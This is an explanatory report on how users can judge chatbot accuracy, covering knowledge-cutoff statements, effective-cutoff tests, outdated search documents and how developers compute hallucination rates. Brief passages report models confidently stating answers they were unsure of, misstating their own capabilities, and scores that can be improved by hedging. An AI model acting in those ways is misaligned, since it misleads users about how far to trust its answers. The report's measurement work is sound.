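In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested false advice in a more familiar setting. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, and each person sent it one question from a prepared list. The assistant gave false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Its style was highly conversational for some people and less conversational for others.

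People found the false advice more credible when the assistant was more conversational. The researchers attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", their term for the belief that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. A conversational style is not evidence that ginger treats cancer, so any trust it adds is unrelated to accuracy.

The experiment also showed people either a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a button they had to click to check the answer before continuing, an optional button to check it, or nothing. The icon alone did not reduce trust, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State news release (McVerry, 2026). Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the answer. When checking was optional, nearly half checked.

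People who chose to check may already have been more sceptical, which would exaggerate the apparent benefit of the optional button. The compulsory button avoids this problem, since everyone in that group had to click it. But because all the advice was false, the experiment can't show whether checking would also help people accept true advice.

### Who can supply the record

Outside a laboratory, users rarely get the quick, conclusive feedback that helped participants in Experiments 1 and 3. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice on diet or investments may wait years to see the result, and someone who follows its advice on a job application and isn't hired can't easily tell whether the advice was the reason. Many historical questions never get a definite answer.

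Even users who check answers may check too few to learn much. In the earlier example, 65% of the model's claims about drug doses were true. A user who looked up four of them would have an 18% chance of finding no errors, and might conclude that the model was excellent on doses. A developer who checked 400 randomly chosen such claims would usually get within five percentage points of the true figure. The problem grows as models improve. If 2.7% of answers contain a major error, as in the test of ChatGPT-5.5 on respiratory questions, a user would have to check 37 answers on average to find the first one.

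When users get no feedback on a model's answers, someone else must supply its track record. A developer or an independent tester can check far more answers than any one user. The record needs to cover the kind of question the user is asking. Users also need a way to check individual claims, as shown by the participants who accepted wrong advice from an adviser that had always been right before.

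## Knowledge-cutoff statements

Someone who asks a chatbot for a visa fee or the name of a minister needs to know how recent its information is. Users who know the model's cutoff date can trust it less about anything that happened later. Unlike an overall accuracy figure, a date could therefore help them tell doubtful claims from sound ones. This works only if the model's knowledge really ends around that date and users can tell which of their questions have answers that changed after it.

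### What the date refers to

Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further on sample answers and people's ratings of its replies. A cutoff may be the last day on which the developer collected data for any stage of training, the end date of the pretraining text, or the date up to which the training data cover events well. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers use the term differently. If the date covers only pretraining, the model can still get a little newer information from later ratings and from the instructions that a product sends with each question.

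A model's good coverage usually ends before its training data does, probably because people go on writing about an event long after it happens. When a developer stops collecting text, most of what will be written about last month's election doesn't exist yet. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore distinguishes a "training data cutoff" from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which "a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable". In October 2025 it gave the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had public training data through July 2025 but reliable knowledge only through January 2025. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* page gives May 2026 for both dates.

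Other developers usually publish one date, according to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026). Temso's *AI knowledge cutoff dates* (2026) lists OpenAI's date for GPT-6.1 Terra as June 1, 2026. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) found a Google date of January 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but no date for three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In June 2026, the website Llamaha also listed January 2025 for the newer Gemini 3 family. A single date could be of either kind, so users can't assume that "January 2025" means the same thing for Gemini as for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

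### Three dates for Claude Sonnet 4.6

Anthropic has published three different dates for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it released in February 2026.

| Where Anthropic published it | Reliable knowledge | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Developer documentation, April 2026 | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| Help page for users, June 2026 | – | August 2025 |
| Transparency Hub, autumn 2026 | May 2025 | May 2025 (public internet text) |

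The first row comes from Anthropic's *Models overview*, the second from Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* and the third from the Hub, where Anthropic (2026) summarizes each model's tests and training. The Hub's May 2025 date covers only text from the public internet, so Anthropic could have added other data up to January 2026, which may explain some of the mismatch. It doesn't explain why there are two different dates for reliable knowledge, or why the help page gives the documentation's reliable date as the end of the training data.

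The help page also mixes the two kinds of date in one list. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it gives July 2025, which the documentation lists as the training date. A reader would conclude that Sonnet 4.6 is one month more up to date than Haiku 4.5, but in the documentation the gap is six months for both kinds of date.

For newer models, the problem is missing information. By October 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* gave a single date, June 2026, for each of the four current Claude models. It referred readers to the Transparency Hub for the two kinds of cutoff, but the Hub had no cutoff entry for any of them.

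### Measuring an effective cutoff from old web pages

A model's answers can lag well behind its training data, so even a consistently stated cutoff date may not show how current they are. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of whichever version of a source best matches the model's knowledge. They imagine someone asking for tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, unaware that its knowledge of the tax code matches the 2022 version.

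Their method uses perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i after reading the ones before it. A model that gives every token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Text that closely resembles the training data scores lower. The researchers proceeded in four steps:

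1. They took about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles and downloaded each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. They computed a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the scores and averaged the rest.
4. They rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1 and took the lowest month as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

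"Dated Data" tested which month's version of Wikipedia articles each model predicted best. For three models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, it was March 2020, which matches the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile. The RedPajama model's best month was in mid-2019, although its training data included a copy from March 2023.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for passages resembling the articles and matched each to the closest monthly version. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data predated 2023. Most of it came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages released in periodic "dumps". A 2023 dump contains pages that were online that year, including copies of Wikipedia articles that other sites had made years earlier and never updated. The developers of another model, FalconRW, removed every page hosted by Wikipedia, but the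 model still fitted Wikipedia's text from around January 2020 best because other sites had copied it.

Developers try to delete duplicate pages, but their filters miss many copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbering, as well as some exact duplicates. The old versions therefore appear many times in the data, while the recent official copy may appear once. The Pile's creators had avoided this by including their 2020 copy three times. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of one Pile model trained without the extra copies and found that its effective cutoff was earlier and less sharp.

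The results differed for news articles because newspapers publish new articles instead of revising old ones every month. The models' perplexity on New York Times articles began to rise with those from early 2020, when the models' web data ended. A model can thus have a later effective cutoff for news than for pages that people keep revising, such as tax guidance or a list of office holders.

The method needs the model's probabilities, which developers of closed chatbots often don't provide. It also shows only which version of a text the model fits best, and the model may still give the newer fact when asked.

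### Measuring it with questions about the news

Pęzik and colleagues needed only the models' answers. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and used a DeepSeek model to draft about 8,400 questions from them. They then hand-picked 1,713 of these, about seven per week, that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, such as when the actor Adan Canto died. Each model had to answer briefly or write "I don't know". A DeepSeek model scored the answers from 0 to 2 for how well they matched the reference answers, and it agreed closely with two human raters on a sample of 500.

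The researchers then ordered the scores by date and used an algorithm called PELT to look for sudden drops. PELT divides the series into stretches, choosing the breaks that minimize the spread of scores within each stretch plus a penalty for every extra break. The penalty keeps the algorithm from treating every chance dip in the scores as a cutoff. PELT can find several breaks, so it doesn't assume that a model's knowledge ends all at once.

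| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Breaks found by the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | August 2024 | August 2024 | January 2023, March 2024 |
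| DeepSeek-V3.1 | none | October 2023 | July 2024 |

The developer's published cutoff was about right for Grok-4 but roughly ten months too late for gpt-oss-120b. The average score of gpt-oss-120b fell from 0.72 to 0.19 on events after its knowledge ran out, yet it declined only 32% of those questions and got most of the others wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of questions about events after December 2024. A published cutoff therefore matters much more to users of gpt-oss-120b.

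Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, almost two years before its stated cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its developer trained it in phases, with less data on later events. But at least eleven models from nine developers had a break in the second half of that month, which makes a shared cause more likely. The questions may have become harder then, or there may have been less text online about later news. Grok-4 had no such break, so the later questions were still answerable.

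Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable. For four of the six models in the table, the answer was at least nine months earlier than the developer's date. A model generates claims about itself as it does any other claim, from patterns in its training. gpt-oss-120b may have learned the date September 2021 from text about GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, which had that stated cutoff. Such answers can cause needless suspicion. In *Stealth Model Swap?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user suspected that OpenAI had secretly replaced GPT-5.5 because the model gave its cutoff as June 2024. Llamaha lists the official date as December 1, 2025.

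A test that estimates a model's cutoff from its answers can also give too early a date, because developers train models to decline questions about recent events. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with an October 2023 cutoff when President Biden met President Xi in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date and city. They caution that this may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October.

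### When a model knows of a change but gives the old answer

On July 1, 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, abolished districts, and replaced about 10,000 communes and wards with 3,321. Official tables give the new province for every old address, which makes the reform an unusually clean test of whether models' knowledge is current. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on these changes. A typical question, in Vietnamese, gave a commune's old district and province and asked which province the commune was in. The models were asked this first with no added phrase, then with "as of" and a post-reform month at the start, and then with a phrase that mentioned the 2025 reorganization.

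A model counted as knowing the reform if it gave only the new province for at least half of the places tested when the question mentioned the reorganization. At least 20 models passed, but 14 of these gave only the new province in at most 11% of plain questions. Adding the date, with no hint that anything had changed, raised six models to 100%. It helped others much less, including Claude Haiku 5.5, which reached 20%.

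In many of the failures, the model did not mention the change, though some models did. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only the old province in 92% of its plain answers. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the old province first but then mentioned the change in 70% of its answers, so a user who read to the end would have learned of it.

A question that names an abolished district might reasonably be about the old map, so Phan and Nguyen also asked about places by their new names, without the district. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then usually gave the new province first, so they may have interpreted the original questions as being about the old map. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so for 49%.

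The Claude results show that a cutoff date can be of little help to a user here. Anthropic gives May 2026 as the reliable cutoff for Claude Opus 5, ten months after the reform. The model had information about the reform, yet it gave the new province alone in at most 10% of its answers to plain questions. A user who checked the cutoff would have become more confident in an answer that was probably out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lacked information about the reform and gave the new province alone in at most 5% of its answers, however the researchers asked the question. Of Anthropic's three dates for that model, only the earliest, May 2025, would have given a user reason to doubt the answer.

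No single date could solve this problem. A cutoff divides events into earlier and later ones, but Opus 5 could give the old or the new answer about the same event, depending on how the question was worded. If Anthropic moved the date back to June 2025 to be safe, users would have to doubt everything else the model had learned about the following eleven months, and they would still get no warning about earlier changes with the same problem. Phan and Nguyen suggest that the model may answer from the old map because so much older text describes it, which would be the same imbalance Cheng and colleagues found in web data.

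Knowledge of an event also varies with the level of detail. GPT-6 could name the new province for all 29 provinces that had merged into provinces with different names, but the new ward for only 40% of the renamed wards tested, even when the prompt mentioned the reorganization. Several other models that could name the new provinces could name at most 4% of the new wards.

With today's date in the hidden instructions that developers attach to each question, 10 of 12 models answering without step-by-step reasoning still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of answers. Putting the date in the question itself worked better, and when reasoning was also turned on, seven of eight models never gave the old province alone. However, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 also began to give a neighbouring province for places whose province hadn't changed, which lowered their accuracy on those places by about 20 percentage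 points.

These results come from one reform, one language and questions built from templates. Repeating some of the tests changed the overall rates by up to 10 percentage points. The exact percentages won't apply to other subjects, but the gap between plain and dated questions is far too large to be due to sampling error.

### What web search changes

A chatbot that searches the web can report events from after its cutoff, so the date matters only for claims the model makes without searching. Users often can't tell which claims those are. The model, or the software around it, also has to detect when a question needs a search, even if the question doesn't appear to be about recent events, such as "Which province is this commune in?"

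When the chatbot does search, it may find an old page. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. The researchers asked models each question without any document, then repeated the questions each model had answered correctly, adding a document that briefly stated the old guidance and its year. Llama 3.1 then answered 30% of these questions wrong, and Qwen2.5 answered 37% wrong, without any instruction to follow the document. When instructed to follow the document if it conflicted with their existing knowledge, they answered 66% and 75% wrong.

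Newer and more accurate models can fail in the same way. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without a document, but it abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers when given one outdated document. Search can therefore make an up-to-date model less accurate when it returns outdated documents. Current documents can improve an outdated model's answers, since the models Ahmed and colleagues tested followed them in 97% to 100% of trials.

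Dates on the documents made little difference. In 50 cases, Ahmed and colleagues changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, so that the guidance in the old document was either still in force or out of date. The models' answers barely changed. When the researchers added an explicit statement of when the guidance had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases and the largest Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. In Phan and Nguyen's study, small models that didn't know about the Vietnamese reform gave outdated answers 14% to 30% of the time when given both an old and a new passage, and dating the passages reduced this by at most four percentage points.

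These rates don't measure how often real searches mislead people. A search engine normally returns several pages and often favours recent ones, whereas Ahmed and colleagues gave models a single document, chosen because it was outdated. When they instead supplied a mix of older and newer documents and ranked the newer ones higher, outdated documents misled the models 4.6 to 10 percentage points less often. That improvement depended on accurate dates, and many web pages have no reliable date.

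### What a more useful statement would contain

None of these studies tested people, so they can't show whether a cutoff date changes how much users trust an answer. Researchers could show the date to a random half of participants and ask everyone how likely each answer is to be right. The questions would need to cover events before and after the cutoff, with true and false answers for both periods. If the date helped, people who saw it would be more doubtful than the others about later events, but no less confident about earlier ones. There is some reason for pessimism, since Liao and Sundar's warning icon alone didn't reduce trust in false health advice, and many cutoffs appear only in documentation written for programmers.

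A developer could make its knowledge-cutoff statement much more accurate by saying which kind of date it gives, using the same date on every page, and publishing tested dates for separate subjects, such as tax law, drug guidance and software. Cheng and colleagues argue that users need cutoffs for particular sources. Anthropic already tells users in *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* that a model's knowledge is uneven and thin on rare, recent or niche topics, but it doesn't give a date for each topic.

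Producing those dates would take more questions than current tests contain. If Pęzik and colleagues divided their 1,713 questions among ten subjects, each subject would have only about three questions per month, too few to locate a break precisely. The tests should also use questions without dates, since most users ask that way. If every question in a test of the Vietnamese reform had included a date, several models would have looked far more up to date than their users would find them.

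Users would still have to notice that an answer might have changed. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 indirectly whether factory workers with a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre needed intervention. The answer relied on older, less protective American standards, omitted the limit the European Union had adopted at that level in February 2024, and included no warning that its information might be out of date. Few people would think of the question as one about recent events. A note on the answer that such limits change, with the date of the rule the model used, would help more than a cutoff date on another page.

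Such a flag has to be selective. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them about facts that often change, and 40 of those 100 are out of date while all the other answers are right. Using the earlier losses of 1 for a check and 4 for a missed error, a user without a flag faces a 4% chance of error per answer, checks nothing and loses 160. With a flag on the 100 answers, the user knows that each has a 40% chance of being wrong, checks them all and loses only 100. If only 20 of the 100 were out of date, the chance of error would be 20%, below the 25% at which checking is worthwhile, and the flag would save nothing.

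The flag could save more if it helped the user choose which of those 100 answers to check. For an old address in Vietnam, "This province merged with another in July 2025" is more useful than "This may be out of date" because it includes what changed and when. The same kind of information helped the large models in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment to stop following old guidance.

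## How accuracy figures are produced and published

A cutoff date doesn't help with a question whose answer hasn't changed in years, such as how much of an old antibiotic to give. The user needs to know how often the model gets similar questions wrong. Developers publish error rates, usually as a hallucination rate, the share of claims or answers judged false or unsupported in a test. To produce one, a developer chooses questions, collects the model's answers, splits them into claims, grades the claims and divides the number of errors by some total. Different choices at these steps can change the figure for the same model severalfold.

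### Choosing the questions

A model's measured error rate can vary widely with the questions it is asked. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, hallucinated 33% of the time on one of OpenAI's tests, according to Candid.Technology. In ChatGPT conversations, 12.7% of its claims were wrong. On LongFact, a test that asks for long answers, 5.1% were wrong, as HumanProgress reported. These tests also differed in other ways, but a user who saw only one of the figures would have had no reason to expect the others to be so different.

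OpenAI described its more recent method most clearly in August 2026, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an update to ChatGPT. It used three sets of prompts:

- prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts;
- conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error;
- difficult medical, legal and financial prompts.

OpenAI chose all three sets of prompts to be hard, and it warns that the results don't show how often ChatGPT makes mistakes in ordinary use. Hard questions are useful for comparing models, since a test on which every model scores 99% doesn't show which is more accurate. But someone who applied the error rate from hard questions to an easy one would trust the answer too little. The size of an improvement also depends on the set. GPT-5.6 Luna's error rate was more than 60% lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.5 Instant, on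 the high-stakes prompts, but only about 30% lower on the other two sets.

Testing on questions that earlier models got wrong also tends to exaggerate a new model's improvement. Suppose an old and a new model each get 10% of all questions wrong, but their errors are unrelated. On a test made up only of the old model's errors, the old model will get every question wrong if it repeats its answers, while the new one will get only 10% wrong. The new model looks ten times better, even though the two are equally accurate overall. OpenAI's flagged conversations come from several earlier models, so the bias is probably smaller than in this example, but it still favors the new model. The conversations also contain only errors that users noticed.

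OpenAI has a way to estimate how often problems occur in ordinary use. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes drawing a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, having the new model rewrite the last reply, and grading the results automatically. OpenAI used this method to predict that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. When it checked the method on a model already in use, the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2. OpenAI also looked for fabricated facts in a similar simulation and called the rate very low, but cautioned that the grading model was less precise for this category. That part of the card concerns misaligned behaviour, so it may not cover ordinary mistakes. A similar estimate for all factual errors, split by subject, would be much closer to what users need.

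### Splitting answers into claims and grading them

Suppose a chatbot writes that Nairobi is the capital of Kenya and lies on the coast. One of these two claims is false, so the error rate is 50%. If the software that splits the answer into claims also counts "Nairobi is a city" and "Kenya is a country", the rate falls to 25%. Padding an answer with obvious facts therefore lowers its error rate per claim, even if the part the user cares about is wrong.

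Grading is easiest when the question has one short, known answer. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), for example, gives a grading model the question, the correct answer and the answer to be checked. The paper prints the grader's instructions, which are to be "lenient with formatting differences but strict on factual content" and to return a verdict, a confidence and a brief reason. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), graders built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 responses to such questions. Their agreement doesn't prove that they are right, because two models can make the same mistake.

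Long answers have no answer key, so OpenAI gives its grading model access to the web and has it look for factual errors. To test the grader used for GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI had people independently judge the claims the grader had extracted. Their judgments matched the grader's 75% of the time. OpenAI looked at the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

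The grader and human checkers agreed on 75% of claims. The grader marked 12.7% of o3's claims as wrong, so a person who accepted every claim without checking would have agreed with it about 87% of the time. This comparison may be unfair, because the sample that people checked may have contained more doubtful claims than usual. Still, the exact error rate deserves little confidence when the grader and human checkers disagree more often than the model makes errors.

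Grading mistakes distort comparisons as well. If a model's true error rate is e, and the grader catches a share s of false claims and wrongly flags a share f of true ones, the published rate will be

measured rate = s × e + f × (1 − e)

If a grader catches 90% of errors (s) and wrongly flags 5% of correct claims (f), a model that is wrong 5% of the time has a measured error rate of 9.3%, and one that is wrong 2% of the time has a measured rate of 6.7%. The second model makes 60% fewer errors, but its measured rate is only 28% lower. As models improve, a growing share of the measured rate comes from the grader's false alarms.

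The grader also needs rules for claims that are neither clearly true nor clearly false. Human graders for *HalluScore* (2026) don't count a cautious answer as a hallucination unless it includes a phrase such as "many people believe". Under these rules, a model could improve its score by hedging more, without getting more answers right. Some tests report unresolved claims separately. In February 2026, Wizwand's *Hallucination Suppression on HealthBench Hallu* listed 2.37% of GPT-5.2-High's health claims as refuted and 2.78% as uncertain. For Baichuan-M3-235B, a Chinese medical model, the figures were 2.45% and 2.07%. GPT-5.2-High ranks slightly ahead when only refuted claims count, but adding uncertain claims puts Baichuan-M3-235B ahead.

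### Dividing by claims or by answers

In August 2025, OpenAI published a chart of results from ChatGPT conversations with web browsing turned on. It included both of the usual denominators:

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Answers with at least one major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 (fast version) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
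| GPT-5 (thinking version) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

Reporters could accurately have written that about one in eight of o3's claims were wrong, or that more than one in five of its answers contained an error. The choice of measure also affects which older model looks better, since o3 did very slightly better than GPT-4o per claim and slightly worse per answer. The per-answer rate depends partly on length, because longer answers have more chances to contain an error.

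The two columns also count different things, because the second includes only major errors. An average o3 answer contained 7.7 correct claims and, based on the 12.7% figure, about 1.1 wrong ones. If errors were spread randomly across answers, about 70% of answers would have contained at least one. The published figure is only 22%, so errors must have clustered in a few answers, or many must have been minor. Minor errors are the likelier explanation for the thinking version of GPT-5. It made about one wrong claim in every three answers, and if all of these were in the 4.8% of answers with a major error, each of those answers would have contained about seven.

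A user who wants one fact from an answer needs the error rate per claim, while a user who will act on the whole answer needs the error rate per answer. Users can't safely calculate one from the other. By December 2025, OpenAI's figures for the thinking version of GPT-5 were 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses, according to AIGazine. The rate per claim was a quarter of what it had been in August, but the rate per answer was 50% higher. A change in the model's accuracy could hardly explain both shifts, so OpenAI had probably changed the prompts, the grading or the way it counted claims.

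Relative figures are also hard to interpret. Van Weelie (2026), in *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*, reported that responses with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. His summary described this as 68% fewer factual errors, which isn't the same, since one response can contain several. A fall of 68% could also mean a drop from 25% to 8% or from 5% to 1.6%. Under the earlier assumptions, in which checking is worthwhile above a 25% chance of error, the user couldn't tell from this figure whether to check.

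### Questions the model declines

A model can avoid errors by saying that it doesn't know. For SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions described earlier, OpenAI has therefore reported accuracy and hallucination rate separately. But "hallucination rate" can mean a share of all questions, of the questions the model tried to answer, or of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

AA-Omniscience, a factual-knowledge test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. AIGazine reported that GPT-5.4, an earlier 2026 model, had an accuracy of about 50% and a hallucination rate of about 89%. Of every 1,000 questions, the model therefore got about 500 right and 445 wrong, and gave no full answer to the other 55.

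Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, behaved very differently on ECLeKTic, a test of factual knowledge across languages. It was wrong on 12.1% of questions and unsure on 55.2%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the model's system card. If it got the remaining 32.7% right, the same results give these rates:

| | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of questions attempted | Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly |
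|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 on AA-Omniscience | 44.5% | 47% | 89% |
| Claude Mythos Preview on ECLeKTic | 12.1% | 27% | 18% |

The tests differ, so readers can't use the table to compare how much the models know, but it shows how much the wrong denominator can mislead. Someone reading an answer already knows that the model didn't decline, so the relevant rate is the one in the middle column. That rate is more than twice the 12.1% in the summary for Mythos Preview, and about half the 89% in the headline for GPT-5.4.

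Abstention also explains how a model can become more accurate and hallucinate more at the same time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports both changes relative to Claude Opus 4.8. Suppose that out of 100 questions, an old model gets 50 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 30, while a new one gets 60 right, gets 25 wrong and declines 15. The new model answers more questions correctly, but a slightly larger share of the answers it gives are wrong (29.4%, up from 28.6%). Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

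### Test settings and product settings

Many models can do more or less reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the best score at any reasoning setting. OpenAI ran those tests in its research environment or through its interface for programmers, and says ChatGPT's output may differ slightly because it has different hidden instructions and tools. For the August card, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings available in the product, because most use happens at those settings. Figures from the two documents may therefore reflect different amounts of reasoning.

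Picking the setting that scores best also makes a model look more accurate than it is, because some settings score well by chance. If a model's true error rate is 5% at each of five settings, and the developer tests each on a different set of 500 questions, the lowest of the five results will be about 3.9% on average.

Different versions of a model can also share a name. The GPT-5.6 Sol on the Astra launch page is the version that programmers and users of some work products get. OpenAI notes that the version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations is slightly different.

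For many questions, web search probably affects accuracy more than any of this. GPT-5 got 0.8% of claims wrong on LongFact when it could browse, and HumanProgress reports that the model did worse when it couldn't. In a separate test on scientific literature, it got 39% of citations wrong without internet access. An error rate measured with search on is therefore a poor guide to answers the chatbot gives without searching.

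### Breakdowns in recent system cards

The August card gives results by claim and by response for three separate sets of prompts, but one set combines medicine, law and finance. OpenAI's other recent cards offer less. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the only hallucination test uses conversations that users had flagged. It measures how often the new model makes any factual error and how often it repeats the one the user reported. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings. It expects error rates on this test to be much higher than in normal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, also contain only this hallucination test.

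OpenAI reports health performance separately, as a score on a test called HealthBench rather than as an error rate. Graders award points when a response meets certain criteria, and OpenAI adjusts the total for length. A response can lose points by leaving something out, so Astra's score of 64.7 on the version for clinicians doesn't mean that 35.3% of its medical claims were false.

Anthropic covers more topics in the Opus 5 card, with separate sections on factual hallucinations, overconfidence, health, search and knowledge in several languages. It also says that the model's output quality varies by language. But a Swahili speaker asking about a drug dose would have to combine results from tests with different questions and scoring to judge how far to trust the answer, and no formula exists for doing that.

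Figures from different developers are also hard to compare. On the Astra launch page, OpenAI's hallucination benchmark has results for two OpenAI models and blanks for the Claude and Gemini models.

### The changed figures for GPT-6 Astra

That benchmark became the subject of a dispute within a day of Astra's release on September 3, 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, an article for Fortune, compared archived copies of the launch page and found that the hallucination rates had changed twice:

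| Time (US Eastern) | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| September 3, 2:23 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| September 3, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| September 4, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% |

A spokesperson for OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. The spokesperson said the company had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance available to users. Some of the other changes to the page favoured OpenAI's models, but others raised Anthropic's scores.

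Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised that scores had shifted around a launch, but he wanted companies to report what had changed in a test when they revise a result. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford were more critical, saying that companies can rerun tests under different conditions to get better scores and that the system card had "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items.

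The margin of error depends on the missing number of test items. With 500 items, a rate of 4.2% would have a 95% margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points from chance alone, so the true rate could be anywhere from 2.4% to 6%. With 5,000 items, the margin would be about 0.6 points. The variation of a "few percentage points" that OpenAI describes would be minor for a score of 60%, but it is as large as the whole hallucination rate. Both models' rates also fell by similar amounts, 2.2 and 2.8 points, and later returned to exactly their old values. That looks more like a change in the test or its grading than random variation, though Forlini's article doesn't establish the cause.

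More basically, it is unclear what the benchmark measures. OpenAI lists it under alignment, and reports on the same page that Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misstate its own capabilities in one evaluation. The two rates, 12.2% and 4.2%, differ by a similar factor of 2.9, so the benchmark may count false statements about what the model can do, such as an offer to set a reminder when it can't. In that case, the 4.2% would not measure how often the model is wrong about drug doses or capital cities.

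### Measurements by outsiders

Independent testers have less reason to choose flattering conditions, and they can put the same questions to models from different companies. The November 2026 study of respiratory questions, for example, gives a rate of major errors for three chatbots on one recognisable subject. But OpenAI had announced in August that it was replacing GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT, so the study's result for ChatGPT-5.5 was already of limited use to someone opening the app in November.

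Outside tests can also measure something different from what the user wants to know. The company Vectara tests for "grounded" hallucinations, which occur when a model doesn't stick to a document it has been given. In 2025, TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reported almost equal rates on this test, 1.4% for GPT-5 and 1.49% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 was clearly better than GPT-4o in OpenAI's test of claims about the world.

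For the newest models, users may have only general scores and early impressions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, and it came second on Artificial Analysis's overall index, with 62 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 65. The summary of a Chinese news article, 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), reports complaints from developers that the model hallucinated more. These complaints are weak evidence, because nobody knows how many answers the developers checked or how they chose them. The overall index can't refute them, since it combines many abilities. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) points out that a model can have a lower headline hallucination rate and still be unreliable on some kinds of factual question, or answer a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another.

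### What a usable subject figure needs

A figure for one subject should come with enough information for a reader to judge whether it applies to their question. At a minimum, that means the source of the questions, the denominator, the share of questions the model declined, the product settings, the date and version, and the range of error. Results with search on and off should appear separately. Here is an **invented** specimen for an imaginary chatbot:

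| INVENTED EXAMPLE: adult drug doses, in English | Search on | Search off |
|---|---|---|
| Questions (random sample of users' dose questions, January 2027) | 800 | 800 |
| Declined | 120 (15%) | 200 (25%) |
| Answered | 680 | 600 |
| Answers with at least one wrong dose | 102 (15%) | 156 (26%) |
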